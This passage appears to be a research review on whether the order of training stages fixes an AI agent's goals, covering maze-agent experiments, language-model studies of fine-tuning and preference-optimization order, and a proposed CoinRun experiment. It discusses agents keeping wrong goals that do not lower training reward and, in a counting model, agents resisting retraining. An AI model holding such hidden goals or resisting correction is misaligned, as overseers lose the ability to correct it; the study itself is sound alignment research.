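$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} + \frac{1 - \boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\phi}\rVert^2}\,\boldsymbol{\phi}$$

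If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives red and cross values of 0.5 each. A red diamond is then worth 0.5, so the second stage adds only 0.25 each to red and diamond.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

This is a simple case of screening off. Both two-stage agents value the red diamond and the red cross highly enough to seek them, but they would choose differently between a blue cross and a blue diamond. In the model, more of the same training never removes this difference, because learning stops once the goal reaches its target value. Real agents might behave differently, and Brown and Young acknowledge that much longer training could weaken early values.

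They also tested how much an observer needs to know about an agent's training to predict its choices. They used 298 agents, some trained with a distracting second object in the maze. The table gives the average prediction error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choices.

| Information used | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage |
|---|---|---|
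| Both stages, in order | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Both stages, ignoring order | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| None (equal probabilities) | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

Knowing the first stage improves the predictions a good deal, but knowing the order adds little. In the fit to all agents, the model that ignores order achieves 96% of the improvement over using the last stage alone. In the harder test on two-stage agents, it achieves 79%. These averages understate the effect of order where it should matter, which is when the two goals share exactly one feature, because only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had such goals.

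This is the closest result here to path dependence in a goal, but each agent was trained with only one random seed. The averages over many agents are therefore more trustworthy than any single comparison, and the study did not directly measure how much agents with the same training history differ. The agents were also small image-processing networks, with 4.8 million parameters and at most two stages of training.

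### Training order in language models

Language models usually go through pretraining on large amounts of text, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and often preference optimization, commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Most experiments on the order of these stages measure refusals, expressed values or skills. These measures don't establish which outcome a model will pursue as an agent.

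Some effects of early training persist. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning set the values a model expressed and that preference optimization on widely used datasets barely changed them. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets expressed similar values, so they provided little signal for changing the model's values. When the researchers used answers that differed more in the values they expressed, preference optimization could override the earlier values, so the earlier values had persisted because the later signal was weak, not because they were fixed.

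In other results, later training had more influence. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), synthetic data about AI behaviour changed base models most when it came in the last 9% or the last 1% of base-model training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before, which is what ordinary forgetting would produce.

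*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) comes closer to a common final phase, because its models went through harmless fine-tuning on mathematics before the test. The best time to introduce the interventions depended on how the finished models generated text. With standard sampling, safety held up best when the interventions began about 20% of the way through pretraining. With another method, SafeBeam, it held up best when they began at the start.

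Studies of preference training don't reveal a general rule about overwriting either. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on several objectives in sequence. Later objectives sometimes weakened earlier preferences, sometimes left them stable and sometimes strengthened them, depending on how the objectives were related, how strong the signal was and which came first. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO reduced harmful responses on unfamiliar kinds of prompt by 13.6 percentage points compared with standard DPO, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by up to 3 points. The gain is useful, but it concerns how models respond to harmful requests, not their goals.

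Order certainly affects the weights. Let *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>B</sub>* be the gradients on two data sources, and let the matrices *H<sub>A</sub>* and *H<sub>B</sub>* describe how those gradients change as the weights move. After one small step on A, the gradient on B has changed by about −η*H<sub>B</sub>g<sub>A</sub>*. Comparing one step on each source in the two orders gives

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

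Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used this expression to identify which of two trained models had seen which order. The method was right in 92% of cases across four language models, compared with 50% by chance. The trace faded with further training. A detectable trace can also be too small to matter for behaviour. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) compared reordering the preference data with retraining, a baseline that many studies lack, and found that the two made about as much difference.

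*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that an earlier training setting had a lasting effect on models' logic skills. One group of models trained for 200 steps with DPO's main setting, β, at 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The second group scored lower on logic (−0.12 against +0.29, p = 0.032), although both ended on the same setting. With only five seeds, a test that makes fewer assumptions gave p = 0.0625. The second group also trained for twice as many steps, which could explain some of the difference.

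A direct test of order would train the same model on conduct and task completion in both orders. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) propose such an experiment in *Alignment by Socialization* but have not run it. In their mathematical model, an agent counts how often its environment has rewarded following a rule of conduct and how often it has rewarded completing the task regardless of the rule. The more often the agent has been rewarded for following the rule, the more rewards of the other kind it takes to reverse its habits.

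An agent can resist retraining for a long time even if what it learned first has no special role. For example, if an agent starts with one imaginary observation of each kind and then receives *n* rewards for conduct and *m* for the task, it follows the rule with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 2). After 100 rewards for conduct, it takes more than 100 for the task to make violations more common than compliance, but 25 are enough to raise them from about 1% to 20%. The probability depends only on the totals, so reversing the order of training gives the same agent. A learner with finite memory gives recent experience more weight, so the last stage matters most.

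### How far the recurrent-network findings carry over

Partial training can entrench a partly successful rule in small networks. Bowler's narrowly shaped networks kept responding after every long odour, and some effects of early training persist even when the final training phase is identical. But the odour rule reduced the networks' reward on the full task, so the problem was visible in their scores. Safety researchers worry about a wrong goal that does not reduce reward during training, and the odour experiments did not include one.

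A large system may also have room to learn the exceptions to an early rule while keeping the rule, which a network with a handful of units cannot do. That could make early rules easier to correct in training, or leave them available in situations the exceptions don't cover. Results from small networks cannot show which is more likely. The odour experiments also did not test whether a network would find a new way to reach the same outcome, so "respond after a long odour" may be a fixed response rather than a goal.

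An experiment in CoinRun could test whether training history, the task or chance determines the goal. One group of agents would first train on levels with coins in random places, and another on levels that reward reaching the right-hand end. Both groups would then train on identical levels with the coin at the right-hand end, where either goal earns full reward, and continue long after their scores matched. The final test would move the coin. If history determines the goal, the first group should still go to the coin, while the second runs past it. If the task determines it, both groups should run right, as agents trained from scratch do. A similar mixture of the two behaviours in both groups would suggest that chance determines it.
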